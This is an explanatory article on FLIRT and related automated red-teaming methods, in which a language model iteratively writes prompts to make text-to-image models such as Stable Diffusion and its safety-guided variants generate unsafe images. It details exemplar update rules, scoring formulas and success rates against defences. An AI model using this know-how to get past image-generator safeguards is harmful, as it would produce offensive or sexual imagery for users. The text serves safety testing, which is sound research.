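# In-context feedback-loop prompt search against text-to-image models

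## Why language models are used to search for image-generator failures

In-context feedback-loop prompt search is a method for finding prompts that cause an image generator to produce unsafe pictures. A language model writes a prompt modeled on a short list of examples, the generator turns the prompt into a picture, and image classifiers score the picture. The score determines whether the prompt joins the list and influences the prompts the language model writes next. *FLIRT: Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of the method.

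### Text-to-image models and unsafe images

A text-to-image model takes a written description, the prompt, and returns a picture to match. The models in the early experiments are diffusion models. Such a model starts from random noise, estimates how the noise differs from a clean picture, subtracts a little of that estimate, and repeats this for around 50 steps. The prompt comes in at every step. As Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, set out, the model makes one noise estimate without the prompt (call it u) and one with it (p), and then exaggerates the difference between them:

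estimate used = u + s × (p − u)

The number s is the guidance scale. A larger s ties the picture more closely to the prompt.

Mehrabi and colleagues call a picture unsafe if seeing it could offend, insult or threaten somebody, or otherwise make them anxious, a definition they take from earlier work by Timnit Gebru and others on documenting datasets. Schramowski and colleagues had already made this definition more concrete with seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They conceded that the list is incomplete and that judgements differ between cultures. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that no universal definition of safety can exist, so testers should collect ratings from people with different values and experiences.

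An automatic search cannot rely on human raters to judge every image, so in practice two classifiers do this. Q16 detects inappropriate content in general, and NudeNet detects nudity. An image counts as unsafe if at least one of them flags it. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produce an unsafe image, so it depends on what these classifiers recognise.

### Red teaming and its limits by hand

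Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave, ideally before the public finds them. The obvious method is to ask people to write prompts and look at the results. One large effort, the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, invited participants from several countries to find harmless-looking prompts with harmful results. Quaye and colleagues report that the sexual category was eight times the size of the hate category, and that four rounds produced 6,105 prompts, of which 3,748 remained after duplicates were removed. By comparison, people create 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Hand testing is also expensive and requires someone to look at the pictures.

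Testers cannot save much effort by concentrating on prompts with offensive words, because ordinary-looking prompts often produce inappropriate images too. Schramowski and colleagues built a test set called I2P by searching Lexica, a public collection of user-written prompts and their images, for 26 keywords and phrases. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the 4,703 prompts as toxic, but Stable Diffusion, the generator they studied, produced an inappropriate image 39% of the time. If failures are this common among ordinary-looking prompts, there are far too many candidates for a team of people to try.

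Quaye and colleagues say that prompts from purely automatic methods tend to be monotonous and mechanical, and miss the indirect strategies that people come up with. They combined human writing with automation by having four language models rework 1,000 human-written prompts into 27,650 new ones. The feedback loop also combines the two, since it starts from a handful of human-written seed prompts.

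The method should also work with black-box access, meaning that the tester can submit a prompt and see the output but cannot see the model's weights or calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output. Outsiders usually have only this kind of access to a commercial image service. Methods that use a model's internals often produce strings of nonsense characters, which reveal little about what an ordinary user might encounter. A language model instead writes sentences that a person could plausibly type.

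### In-context learning

Most large language models can imitate a pattern from examples in their input. Suppose the input is an instruction to write ideas for paintings, followed by "a lighthouse in fog", "a tram in the rain" and "a bakery at dawn". The model will likely continue with something like "a harbour under snow". It follows the examples in including weather or time of day, which the instruction did not mention. If the three examples described sleeping animals instead, the next line would probably describe a sleeping animal.

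In-context learning guides a language model through examples in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. Generation from an instruction alone is called "zero-shot", and generation with a few examples is called "few-shot". In red teaming, the language model that writes the test prompts is the red LM, and the model under test is the target model. In-context learning is attractive for red teaming because a tester can redirect the red LM by editing a few lines of text, whereas retraining would need considerable computing power. The results depend heavily on which examples the tester includes.

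### Stable Diffusion and its safer variants

The main targets of the early experiments were Stable Diffusion v1-4 and four modified versions of it. Stable Diffusion suited this work because its developers had released the weights, so researchers could run thousands of prompts on their own machines. It was also known to be weak on safety. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions from the web. LAION-5B's creators had labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers also kept them. The first stage of training used more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, the v1-4 weights came from training version v1-2 for a further 225,000 steps, with the text left out 10% of the time so that the model would learn to make u, the estimate without a prompt.

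Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker that inspects each finished picture and withholds it if necessary, but whoever runs the model can switch the checker off. Safe Stable Diffusion, from Schramowski and colleagues, intervenes earlier, while the picture is taking shape. At each step the model makes a third noise estimate, c, from a text that names hate, violence, nudity and similar content. The formula then becomes:

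estimate used = u + s × (p − u − g), with g = μ × (c − u)

The extra term g pushes the picture away from the unwanted content. The weight μ is zero wherever p exceeds c by at least a threshold λ, and positive elsewhere, so the correction is meant to change only the parts of the picture that are heading towards that content. The method needs no retraining or separate classifier because it uses what the model has learned about such content.

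The four strengths differ in how early the correction starts, how strongly it acts and how much of the image it can affect. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt, and the last column below gives the share that either classifier flagged.

| Version | Steps before correction starts | Safety guidance scale | Threshold λ | Unsafe images on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | no correction | – | – | 39% |
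| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% |

Starting the defence later leaves the picture's composition intact and changes only details. The Weak setting usually removes superficial splashes of blood but may leave nudity in something that looks like an oil painting. Medium tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two highest settings in something closer to a dress. Schramowski and colleagues thought most of the 9% of images still flagged at Max were false alarms, since Q16 flags some unobjectionable pictures. So the strongest setting came close to eliminating the problem on the I2P prompts. But I2P is a fixed list of prompts that nobody had adapted to the defence. Mehrabi and colleagues examined whether the protection survives a search that learns from its own successes.

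All five targets are now old. The software company Hugging Face has retired its ready-made version of the safer variants and no longer tests it, according to its documentation page *Safe Stable Diffusion*. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 was first and Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of v1-4, was last of 165 models. OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5's successor, Images 2.6, in November. The early experiments still show how search methods compare with one another, but their success rates are not reliable estimates for current generators.

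### Stochastic few-shot and its fixed pool

The idea of using one model to red-team another came from work on chatbots. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) looked for questions that would make a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot give offensive replies. Gopher, the language model underlying the chatbot, wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction with no examples. A classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive.

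They then used these questions as a pool of examples. For each new question they drew five from the pool, added them to the instruction and let the red LM continue the list. The draw was random but favoured questions that had worked. The probability of picking question x was

P(x) ∝ exp(r(x) / T)

where r(x) is the classifier's probability, between 0 and 1, that the reply to x was offensive. Perez and colleagues called the method stochastic few-shot generation.

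The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If question A scores 0.9 and question B scores 0.1, A is about 2.2 times as likely as B to be picked next at T = 1, and about 3,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. This difference matters because failures are rare. In a simplified pool where 4% of the questions score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, a draw at T = 1 would pick a high-scoring question less than a tenth of the time, while a draw at T = 0.1 would almost always pick one. Lowering T further mostly affects the choice among questions that already score well.

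With the large red LM and T = 0.1, the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to 7.7%. Perez and colleagues also tried several temperatures with a smaller red LM of 7 billion parameters:

| Method (7-billion-parameter red LM) | Offensive replies | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Stochastic few-shot, T = 1 | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| T = 0.1 | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| T = 0.01 | 11.4% | 24.2% |
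| T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 36.1% |

At the lowest temperature, the method drew offensive replies slightly more often than questions written by paid human adversaries, which did so 11.7% of the time. Somewhat surprisingly, the questions hardly became more alike as the temperature fell, by a standard measure of overlap. They did become ruder, which accounts for part of the gain, and by the last row more than a third were themselves offensive. A filter on incoming text might well stop many of those.

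The more basic limitation is that the pool never changes. A question from the second round may work better than anything in the pool, but it does not become an example for later questions. Lowering the temperature T can make the best examples in the pool more likely to be drawn, but it cannot improve them. Mehrabi and colleagues stress that if the zero-shot prompts are poor, no choice of temperature will make the method work.

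Some of Perez and colleagues' methods did learn from results, but by changing the red LM's weights. Their reinforcement learning method rewarded the red LM for drawing offensive replies, and 42.3% of its questions drew one. But it needed a lot of computing hardware, and its questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

To compare stochastic few-shot with their own method, Mehrabi and colleagues adapted it to images. They generated a pool of 1,000 prompts, drew examples from it with probability proportional to exp(0.5 × (NudeNet + Q16) / T), again with T = 0.1, and used those examples to generate 1,000 new prompts. NudeNet and Q16 here are the two classifiers' probabilities that the picture is unsafe. Because the formula averages them, the draw favours prompts whose pictures score high on both. A picture that scores 0.95 on Q16 and 0.05 on NudeNet counts as a full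 success in the final tally, but its prompt is about 55 times less likely to be drawn next than one whose picture scores 0.9 on both.

The adaptation also used a pool one five-hundredth the size of the original's, so there were fewer good examples to find. However, it used 2,000 prompts in total, while each run of the loop used 1,000. It did worse than every version of the loop in the main experiments, though the small pool may explain some of the gap.

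FLIRT works without the pool. The red LM starts from an instruction and four seed prompts, and writes one new prompt at a time. At each turn it receives a short ordered list of example prompts, called the exemplar list. When a new prompt produces an unsafe picture, an update rule determines whether the prompt joins the list and which one it replaces. A success can therefore influence the next attempt without any change to the red LM's weights. This made it feasible to use a small model, and the main experiments ran on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. The paper first appeared in August 2023, and the conference version (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) followed in November 2024 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

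## One turn of the loop and the influence of the starting prompts

### What happens in one turn

At the start of each turn, the red LM, GPT-Neo, receives four exemplars and an instruction to write prompts for inappropriate pictures. Mehrabi and colleagues put the label "prompt" before each exemplar so that the model could distinguish the exemplars from the instruction. GPT-Neo was trained to continue text rather than follow requests, so in practice it adds another item to the list in the same style.

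The red LM writes the new prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each position. Mehrabi and colleagues kept only the 50 most likely tokens (top-k), and among those only the smallest group that held 95% of the probability (top-p). The program then drew one token at random from that group, favouring the more likely ones. The two cut-offs exclude very unlikely tokens that could turn a prompt into nonsense. The random draw lets the red LM write many different prompts from the same four exemplars, which is useful when no prompt succeeds for a while and the exemplar list stays the same.

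The target model generates an image from the new prompt. Q16 and NudeNet each return a probability that the image is unsafe, and the prompt succeeds if either probability is 0.5 or more. Suppose the list holds prompts A, B, C and D, and the red LM writes E. If E's image gets 0.30 from Q16 and 0.62 from NudeNet, E succeeds. If the next prompt, F, gets 0.48 and 0.47, it fails because neither score reaches 0.5, even though their sum is slightly higher than E's.

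The update rule then acts on any success, but the red LM never receives the picture or the classifiers' scores. If E replaces A, the model's next input contains B, C, D and E, with no sign that E worked or that F was tried and failed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Be a Multitude to Itself*, built a similar loop for testing chatbots, but gave the red LM one high-scoring and one low-scoring example at each turn to keep all the new prompts from deriving from the same few successes.

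The attack success rate covers all 1,000 turns of a run, including the early ones and any repeated prompts. The main experiments with the loop combined four update rules, five target models and three sets of seed prompts, for a total of 60 runs and 60,000 prompts.

### Detailed and less detailed seeds

People write the seed prompts, so the results could depend on how well they do it. Mehrabi and colleagues prepared three seed sets, each with its own instruction and four exemplars, to probe for the seven kinds of unsafe content that Schramowski and colleagues had listed. Set 1 describes its scenes in detail, and Set 2 describes similar scenes in fewer words. Set 3 is entirely new, to check that the results do not depend on the scenes in the other two.

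The researchers suspected that detail mattered, because the safer variants of Stable Diffusion sometimes resisted a brief prompt but not a fuller description of the same scene. They tested this on plain Stable Diffusion with the Scoring rule, which keeps whichever version of the exemplar list scores highest:

| Instruction | Exemplars | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Detailed | 93.2% |
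| Detailed | Less detailed | 79.3% |
| Less detailed | Less detailed | 69.5% |

Shortening the exemplars lowered the score by about 14 points, and changing the instruction as well lowered it by another 10. The second drop is surprisingly large, given that the two instructions differ by only two words. Mehrabi and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, and the process is random, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

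Set 3 suggests that detail matters more than the particular scenes. Its prompts are roughly as detailed as those in Set 1, and its success rate must have been about the same. Mehrabi and colleagues do not report that rate separately, but the average over the three sets was 85.2%, with Set 1 at 93.2% and Set 2 at 69.5%, which puts Set 3 at about 93%. Most of the follow-up experiments, such as those with other red LMs or with the safety checker switched on, used only Set 1, so a tester with plainer seeds might get lower success rates than those experiments suggest.

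The influence of the seeds also depends on the update rule. Averaged over the five targets, the standard deviation of the success rate across the three seed sets was 8 points for Scoring, 15 for Scoring-LIFO, 19 for LIFO and 22 for FIFO. These figures are rough because they rest on only three seed sets and include ordinary variation between runs. The low value for Scoring makes sense, since it can drop a weak seed as soon as the search finds a better prompt. LIFO replaces only the newest exemplar, so three of the four seeds stay in the list to the end, even if they are weak. FIFO drops the oldest exemplar after each success, so no seeds remain after four successes. The search then depends on which prompts worked early, which may explain why FIFO's results varied most.

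### Starting without a working example

Mehrabi and colleagues also varied how many of the four seeds produced an unsafe picture on their own, from none to four. When none did, Scoring and Scoring-LIFO still reached success rates above 40% on plain Stable Diffusion. When two did, Scoring's success rate exceeded 90%.

Some of the seeds in the first case mention violence or hint at sex, and they count as safe only because Stable Diffusion generated nothing objectionable from them. The instruction was also the detailed one from Set 1, which explicitly calls for inappropriate content. So the loop can work without a successful example to start from, but in this experiment it still had plenty of guidance about what to look for.

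A slow start need not matter much over 1,000 turns. If only one prompt in 20 succeeded at first, the loop would need 20 turns on average to find its first success, and the chance of needing more than 100 would be below 1%. The red LM would then have a working example to imitate.

The experiment also suggests that a few strong seeds work better than a full set of middling ones. The two unsafe seeds, which were detailed prompts from Set 1, gave a success rate above 90% when combined with two harmless seeds, compared with 79.3% for four less detailed seeds under the same instruction. This probably depends on Scoring's ability to replace the harmless seeds, which a tester using LIFO might be unable to do.

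### How far the new prompts depart from the seeds

If the red LM only reworded its seeds, a high success rate would be of limited interest, because the testers already expected those prompts to work. Mehrabi and colleagues checked for this with ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score is

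ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The score is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they are identical. For "a tram in the rain at night" and "a tram waits in heavy rain", the longest shared sequence is "a tram in rain", which has four words, so the score is 8/13, or about 0.62.

For each generated prompt, the researchers calculated the overlap with every seed and kept the highest value. They borrowed this procedure from Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes instructions for training language models. Many of the generated prompts had little overlap with any seed. For comparison, they made 1,000 variants of the seeds by substituting words, removing sentences and adding information. These variants stayed much closer to the seeds.

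So the red LM does more than make simple edits to the seed prompts, but ROUGE-L can overstate how new its prompts are. "A boat on the lake" and "one ship crossing calm water" score 0 because they share no words, although they could produce nearly the same picture. The check also compares each prompt only with the seeds, so if the red LM found one new prompt and repeated it 500 times, all 500 copies would count as different from the seeds.

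*PersonaTeaming* (2025) studies whether giving the red LM different personas improves its prompts. It compares successful prompts with their seeds using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The distance between the embeddings of a prompt and its seed should be small if the prompt is a close paraphrase, even if the two share few words.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead records where each test came from as it is created. Its loop tests language models and AI agents that use tools, and labels each test as a direct replay of a seed, an adaptation, an expansion, or a test generated without a seed. On every target with both results, the loop found more failures than replaying the seeds unchanged. We would expect some advantage because the loop deliberately spends more of its budget on weaknesses it has already found. For the same reason, Zhang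 and colleagues warn against treating its failure rates as estimates of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### Evidence that better seeds help only modestly

Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, criticise FLIRT for depending on human-written exemplars. Their method, ICER, uses exemplars from a growing memory of past attempts to rewrite requests that a defended image generator has resisted. In a 2026 version of the paper, they tested how much the starting exemplars matter when that memory is switched off.

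The test used 466 requests for nudity that had failed against all the defended versions of Stable Diffusion in the study. The table shows the share that succeeded after rewriting. "Adversarial" text is meant to produce unsafe pictures, while "ordinary" text only shows how to expand a short caption. ESD and AdvUnlearn are versions of Stable Diffusion that their developers retrained to remove unwanted concepts.

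| Instruction | Exemplars | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 9.01% | 1.93% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 14.81% | 3.22% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 15.24% | 3.86% |
| With the memory added | Drawn from memory | 24.25% | 7.08% |

Chin and colleagues conclude that ICER is not very sensitive to its seeds and that its success comes mainly from the memory, but the figures only partly support this. On ESD, the better starting text raised the number of successful requests from 42 to 71, and the memory then raised it to 113, so the starting text accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement. On AdvUnlearn, the same two steps raised the number from 9 to 18 and then to 33, a similar proportion. The gains look small partly because the requests were so hard.

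The effect is still smaller in percentage points than the one Mehrabi and colleagues found, probably because the exemplars serve a different purpose. In FLIRT, the red LM has little besides the exemplars to determine what the next picture should contain. In ICER, the request already supplies the subject, and the rewritten prompt has to produce a picture similar to the one from the original request. The exemplars only demonstrate a way of rewriting, so poor ones do less damage.

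The choice of red LM may also matter. Chin and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, which is larger than GPT-Neo and trained to follow instructions, so it should need less help from examples. Their results on ESD don't fit this explanation very well, because the adversarial instruction added only two successes to the 27 that came from better exemplars. It should have helped much more if Zephyr relied mainly on instructions.

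The percentages are not comparable between the two studies. Mehrabi and colleagues counted every prompt separately, while Chin and colleagues gave each request up to five rewrites, made three pictures from each rewrite that kept the meaning, and counted the request as a success if any picture was unsafe. Chin and colleagues also used a stricter NudeNet threshold of 0.8, alongside a detector for exposed body parts.

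Chin and colleagues kept the exemplars fixed in their test of starting text. In FLIRT, a good seed can lead to an early success, which enters the list and leads to others, so the seed's influence may grow over the run. Its influence may also fade as better prompts replace the seed. Running ICER's memory from several sets of starting examples would better show which effect is stronger.

Li and colleagues report that their loop against chatbots performed well with various sets of seeds, and they credit the method rather than careful seed selection. But they started with 12 prompts instead of four and made sure that some already worked. Their result is compatible with the finding that two strong seeds were enough for Scoring.

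Seeds can also affect what kinds of failure a search finds. Quaye and colleagues, who expanded human-written prompts without a feedback loop, compared prompts made from seeds alone, from descriptions of attack strategies alone, and from both. NudeNet flagged 40% of the pictures from seeds alone, 51% from strategies alone and 31% from both, while Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 3%, 2% and 36%. They took this as a sign that using only one source of guidance leads to a narrow search, but both classifiers look mainly for sexual content, so the disagreement could come from their errors. They also warn more generally that if the seeds lack variety, a language model may reproduce their biases instead of finding new problems. That warning seems sound, and a list of four exemplars leaves little room for variety.

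### Amazon's use of the loop

FLIRT's developers worked at Amazon, which adapted the method for its own products. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025), a technical report on models including an image generator and a video generator, describes the adapted method. Human evaluators first identified seed prompts that might lead a model to break Amazon's responsible AI rules, which are grouped under headings such as safety, fairness and privacy. For each heading, a red LM wrote new prompts from some of these seeds. The successful prompts went into the next round, and the process continued for a chosen number of rounds.

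Amazon kept the central idea of FLIRT but extended the loop to multi-turn conversations, several languages, and several kinds of input and output. It also used the loop to look for false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Amazon does not explain how the false-refusal search worked. One obvious way would be to start with harmless seeds and count each refusal as a success.

The loop supplemented human testing. Amazon's own testers developed more than 300 attack techniques, and ActiveFence, an outside safety company, wrote over 9,700 prompts. Amazon said it added the automatic method to make red teaming easier to scale up and repeat.

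Amazon's report leaves out most of the details needed to compare this version with the published one. It does not name the red LM, the update rule or the classifiers, or give the number of rounds. It also gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how much the loop found that human testers had missed, or whether it worked as well on images as on text.

In its report on the next generation, Nova 2, Amazon says it upgraded the framework for multilingual and multimodal tests and for tests of models acting as agents. It also adapted the framework to Nova Sonic, a speech model, and Nova Omni, which produces text and images. The results led to changes in the models before release, but Amazon again published no figures for the loop.

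## Four rules for updating the exemplar list

The exemplar list always holds four prompts, so a successful new prompt can be added only by replacing another. Mehrabi and colleagues compared four update rules for doing this. FIFO and LIFO use the order in which the exemplars were added, Scoring uses how well they worked, and Scoring-LIFO uses both.

In the formulas below, (x1, x2, x3, x4) is the current list in the order the red LM reads it, and y is a new prompt that has just produced an unsafe picture.

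### FIFO and LIFO

FIFO stands for "first in, first out" and treats the list as a queue. The new prompt joins at the back, and the exemplar at the front leaves:

(x1, x2, x3, x4) → (x2, x3, x4, y)

LIFO, "last in, first out", treats the list as a stack in which only the top item ever changes. The new prompt takes the place of the most recent exemplar, and the next successful prompt will replace it in turn:

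(x1, x2, x3, x4) → (x1, x2, x3, y)

Mehrabi and colleagues added LIFO because they thought that once FIFO had removed the human-written seeds, new prompts might drift from what the testers intended and become less successful. LIFO keeps most of the seeds in place to prevent this, but in the main experiments FIFO had the higher success rate on four of the five targets.

Both rules are easy to run because they need only a yes or no from the classifiers. But they treat a picture that just reaches 0.5 on one classifier the same as one that both classifiers rate as almost certainly unsafe, so a weak success can replace a much stronger exemplar.

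Amazon appears to use a batch version of this idea for its Nova models, since any successful prompt seems to qualify for the next round.

### Scoring

Scoring compares whole lists. When a new prompt succeeds, the program makes four copies of the current list X and puts the newcomer in a different slot of each copy. With the newcomer in slot 1, for example, the copy is X1 = (y, x2, x3, x4). Including the original, there are five candidates, or m + 1 for a list of m exemplars. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score:

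next list = the X in {X, X1, …, Xm} that maximises Score(X)

Score(X) = Σ λ_i O_i(X)

Each O_i is an objective, which is a number measuring something the tester wants from the list, and λ_i is the weight the tester gives it. The basic objective is attack effectiveness, which adds up the two classifiers' probabilities for all the exemplars:

O(X) = Σ [Q16(x) + NudeNet(x)], summed over the prompts x in the list

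Each prompt adds between 0 and 2 to the list's score, so a list of four prompts scores between 0 and 8. The main experiments used only this objective. A tester can add others, for example to favour varied prompts or mild wording.

Attack effectiveness is a sum over single prompts, and for any objective of this kind the program does not have to score five lists. Let s(x) be the weighted total for one prompt, so that Score(X) = s(x1) + s(x2) + … + s(xm). The copy with the newcomer in slot k differs from the original only in that slot, and all the other terms cancel:

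Score(Xk) − Score(X) = s(y) − s(xk)

Since s(y) is the same whichever exemplar the new prompt replaces, the improvement is largest when s(xk) is smallest. The best exemplar to remove is therefore always the one with the lowest score. If the new prompt does not score higher than that exemplar, no swap can raise the total, and the list stays unchanged.

Mehrabi and colleagues call this shortcut the greedy algorithm. It replaces the lowest-scoring exemplar with the newcomer only if the newcomer's score is strictly higher. The program needs to store only one score per exemplar, including the seeds, so the target model has to make four pictures before the first turn. The example command in the released code's instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, uses the greedy version with 1,000 turns.

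Each swap removes the lowest-scoring prompt, so the list always contains the four highest-scoring prompts among the seeds and the successes so far. The order in which prompts arrive matters only when scores tie.

Scoring adds the two classifiers' probabilities, so it favours pictures that both flag, as the image version of stochastic few-shot did. Once the lowest score on the list is above 1, a prompt whose picture only one classifier flags has little chance of getting onto the list, however high that classifier's probability is. NudeNet detects only nudity, so this should bias the search towards nudity and away from, for example, violence between clothed people.

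### Objectives that compare pairs of prompts

The shortcut fails for objectives that depend on how the exemplars relate to each other. For example, a diversity objective sums the differences between all pairs of exemplars. A new exemplar's contribution depends on which others stay in the list, so no single number can describe its value.

In this case the program uses the general algorithm:

1. Calculate the score of the current list.
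2. For each exemplar in turn, copy the list, put the newcomer in that exemplar's place, and calculate the score of the copy.
3. Keep whichever of the m + 1 lists has the highest score.

To see how this changes the outcome, suppose a list has A at 1.1, B at 1.6, C at 0.9 and D at 1.2, and the newcomer E is almost a copy of B. E and B differ by 0.1, and any other two prompts differ by 0.6. Effectiveness has weight 1 and diversity has weight 2. A four-prompt list with only one of B and E has six pairs that differ by 0.6, so it gets 2 × (6 × 0.6) = 7.2 points for diversity. A list with both has five such pairs and one that differs by 0.1, so it gets 2 × (5 × 0.6 + 0.1) = 6.2 points.

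| Candidate list | Total if E scores 1.3 | Total if E scores 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (no change) | 4.8 + 7.2 = **12.0** | 4.8 + 7.2 = 12.0 |
| E replaces A | 5.0 + 6.2 = 11.2 | 5.4 + 6.2 = 11.6 |
| E replaces B | 4.5 + 7.2 = 11.7 | 4.9 + 7.2 = **12.1** |
| E replaces C | 5.2 + 6.2 = 11.4 | 5.6 + 6.2 = 11.8 |
| E replaces D | 4.9 + 6.2 = 11.1 | 5.3 + 6.2 = 11.5 |

If E scores 1.3, it stays off the list, although the greedy algorithm would have replaced C with it. If it scores 1.7, it replaces B, even though B was the most effective exemplar on the list. This makes sense because E does the same job as B slightly better.

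The extra work takes far less time than generating a single picture. The program can reuse the stored classifier scores and needs no new pictures, so it only has to compute the difference between the new prompt and each of the four exemplars. The more important drawback is that the outcome now depends on the order in which prompts arrive. The program considers one swap at a time and does not bring back discarded prompts, so it may miss a better combination that would need two changes at once.

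### Scoring-LIFO

Under Scoring-LIFO, a newcomer can replace only the most recent exemplar, as in LIFO, and it does so only if the swap raises the list's score. The program compares two lists instead of five:

(x1, x2, x3, x4) → (x1, x2, x3, y) if the new list scores higher; otherwise no change

When attack effectiveness is the only objective, this means checking whether s(y) is greater than s(x4). The other three exemplars stay even if they score far below y.

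Under this rule, if the list has not changed for a set number of turns, the program replaces the most recent exemplar anyway. Mehrabi and colleagues set this number at four turns in their image experiments and five in their text experiments. They say only that the replacement is the new generation, and don't specify whether that prompt must itself have produced an unsafe image.

### One example under all four rules

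The following example starts from the same seeds, with D as the most recent exemplar, and counts only attack effectiveness. Three new prompts then succeed: E with a score of 1.3, F with 0.8 and G with 1.5. They arrive close enough together that Scoring-LIFO does not reach its time limit. Each cell shows the list in the order the red LM would read it, followed by its total.

| | FIFO | LIFO | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO |
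|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D (4.8) | A, B, C, D (4.8) | A, B, C, D (4.8) | A, B, C, D (4.8) |
| After E (1.3) | B, C, D, E (5.0) | A, B, C, E (4.9) | A, B, E, D (5.2) | A, B, C, E (4.9) |
| After F (0.8) | C, D, E, F (4.2) | A, B, C, F (4.4) | A, B, E, D (5.2) | A, B, C, E (4.9) |
| After G (1.5) | D, E, F, G (4.8) | A, B, C, G (5.1) | G, B, E, D (5.6) | A, B, C, G (5.1) |

FIFO ends with the same total it started with. When F arrives, it drops B, the best exemplar, only because B is at the front of the queue. LIFO keeps B but also keeps C, the weakest seed. Scoring removes C as soon as E beats it, leaves F out, and then replaces A with G.

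LIFO and Scoring-LIFO end with the same list, but their lists differ after F arrives. LIFO replaces E with F, while Scoring-LIFO keeps E until a better prompt arrives. If the red LM then had 50 turns without a success, under LIFO it would imitate a list containing F for all 50. Under Scoring-LIFO, it would start with a list containing E, although the time limit would apply after four turns.

The example gives every rule the same three newcomers to make the rules easy to compare. In a real run, the lists would differ after the first success, so the red LM would write different prompts under each rule. A higher total means that the examples worked well on the target, but it does not guarantee more successes, because the method relies on the red LM to write something similar.

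### How the lists change over a long run

The table covers three successes, but a run of 1,000 turns may have several hundred. Over a run that long, the rules differ much more.

Under FIFO, the fourth success replaces the last seed prompt. From then on, the red LM imitates only its own earlier prompts, and the instruction is the only human-written text left in its input. Every exemplar has then worked at least once, which is an advantage if the seeds were poor. But the list holds only the last four successes, so a whole type of content can disappear from it by chance.

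If each success were equally likely to be violence or nudity, whatever is on the list, getting four in a row of the same type would take 15 successes on average. The list would then contain no example of the other type. This should happen sooner in practice, because the red LM tends to write more of whatever the list already contains. The search could still return to the missing type, since the instruction covers inappropriate content in general, but it would have no example to work from.

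LIFO cannot drift this far because three of its four exemplars are seeds that it never replaces. This also limits how much the list can improve. In the example, A, B and C contribute 3.6 points, so a LIFO list can score at most 5.6, even if the fourth exemplar gets a perfect score. A Scoring list reaches 5.6 after three successes and could in theory rise to 8.

Scoring makes it harder to enter the list as the run goes on. A newcomer has to beat 0.9 at the start of the example, 1.1 after E and 1.2 after G. In a simple model where the scores of the seeds and the successful newcomers all come from the same distribution, the nth newcomer enters if it is among the best four of the n + 4 prompts so far, which has probability 4 / (n + 4). That is 80% for the first success and about 4% for the hundredth. Over 500 successes the list would change about 19 times, compared with 500 times under FIFO or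 LIFO.

The real number of changes is probably higher, because better exemplars should lead to better new prompts. But no prompt can score above 2, so the improvement must eventually slow. This helps the red LM exploit a weakness, since it keeps its best examples. It is less useful for finding new weaknesses, because the red LM may continue from the same four prompts for hundreds of turns.

Scoring can also keep prompts that were just lucky. The same prompt can produce a different picture each time, but the program stores the score from one picture and does not test the prompt again. Some of the highest-scoring exemplars will therefore usually produce worse pictures than the one that was scored. FIFO doesn't preferentially keep good prompts, but it removes lucky ones within four successes.

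A list can also fill up with copies of one prompt. Under FIFO, this happens if the same prompt succeeds four times in a row. It can also happen under Scoring, because attack effectiveness does not penalise duplicates. In the example, if the red LM writes B again and the new picture scores 1.6, the copy replaces the weakest exemplar, and the next input contains B twice. Four copies of B would total 6.4, more than any list of different prompts in the example can reach. Under LIFO and Scoring-LIFO, one prompt cannot fill the whole list as long as the three permanent seeds differ, and Mehrabi and colleagues generally found fewer repeated prompts under these two rules.

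Without its time limit, Scoring-LIFO would stop changing its list even sooner than Scoring would. A new prompt must beat the best score the top slot has ever held, and under the same simple model the nth new prompt does so with probability 1 / (n + 1), or about six times in 500 successes. The list would soon consist of three untouched seeds and one very strong prompt that almost no new prompt could replace.

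Forced replacement solves this by again lowering the score a new prompt must beat. Suppose the list is A, B, C, G and four turns pass without a change. If the next prompt scores 0.8, it replaces G, and the total falls from 5.1 to 4.4. After that, any successful prompt that scores above 0.8 can join the list.

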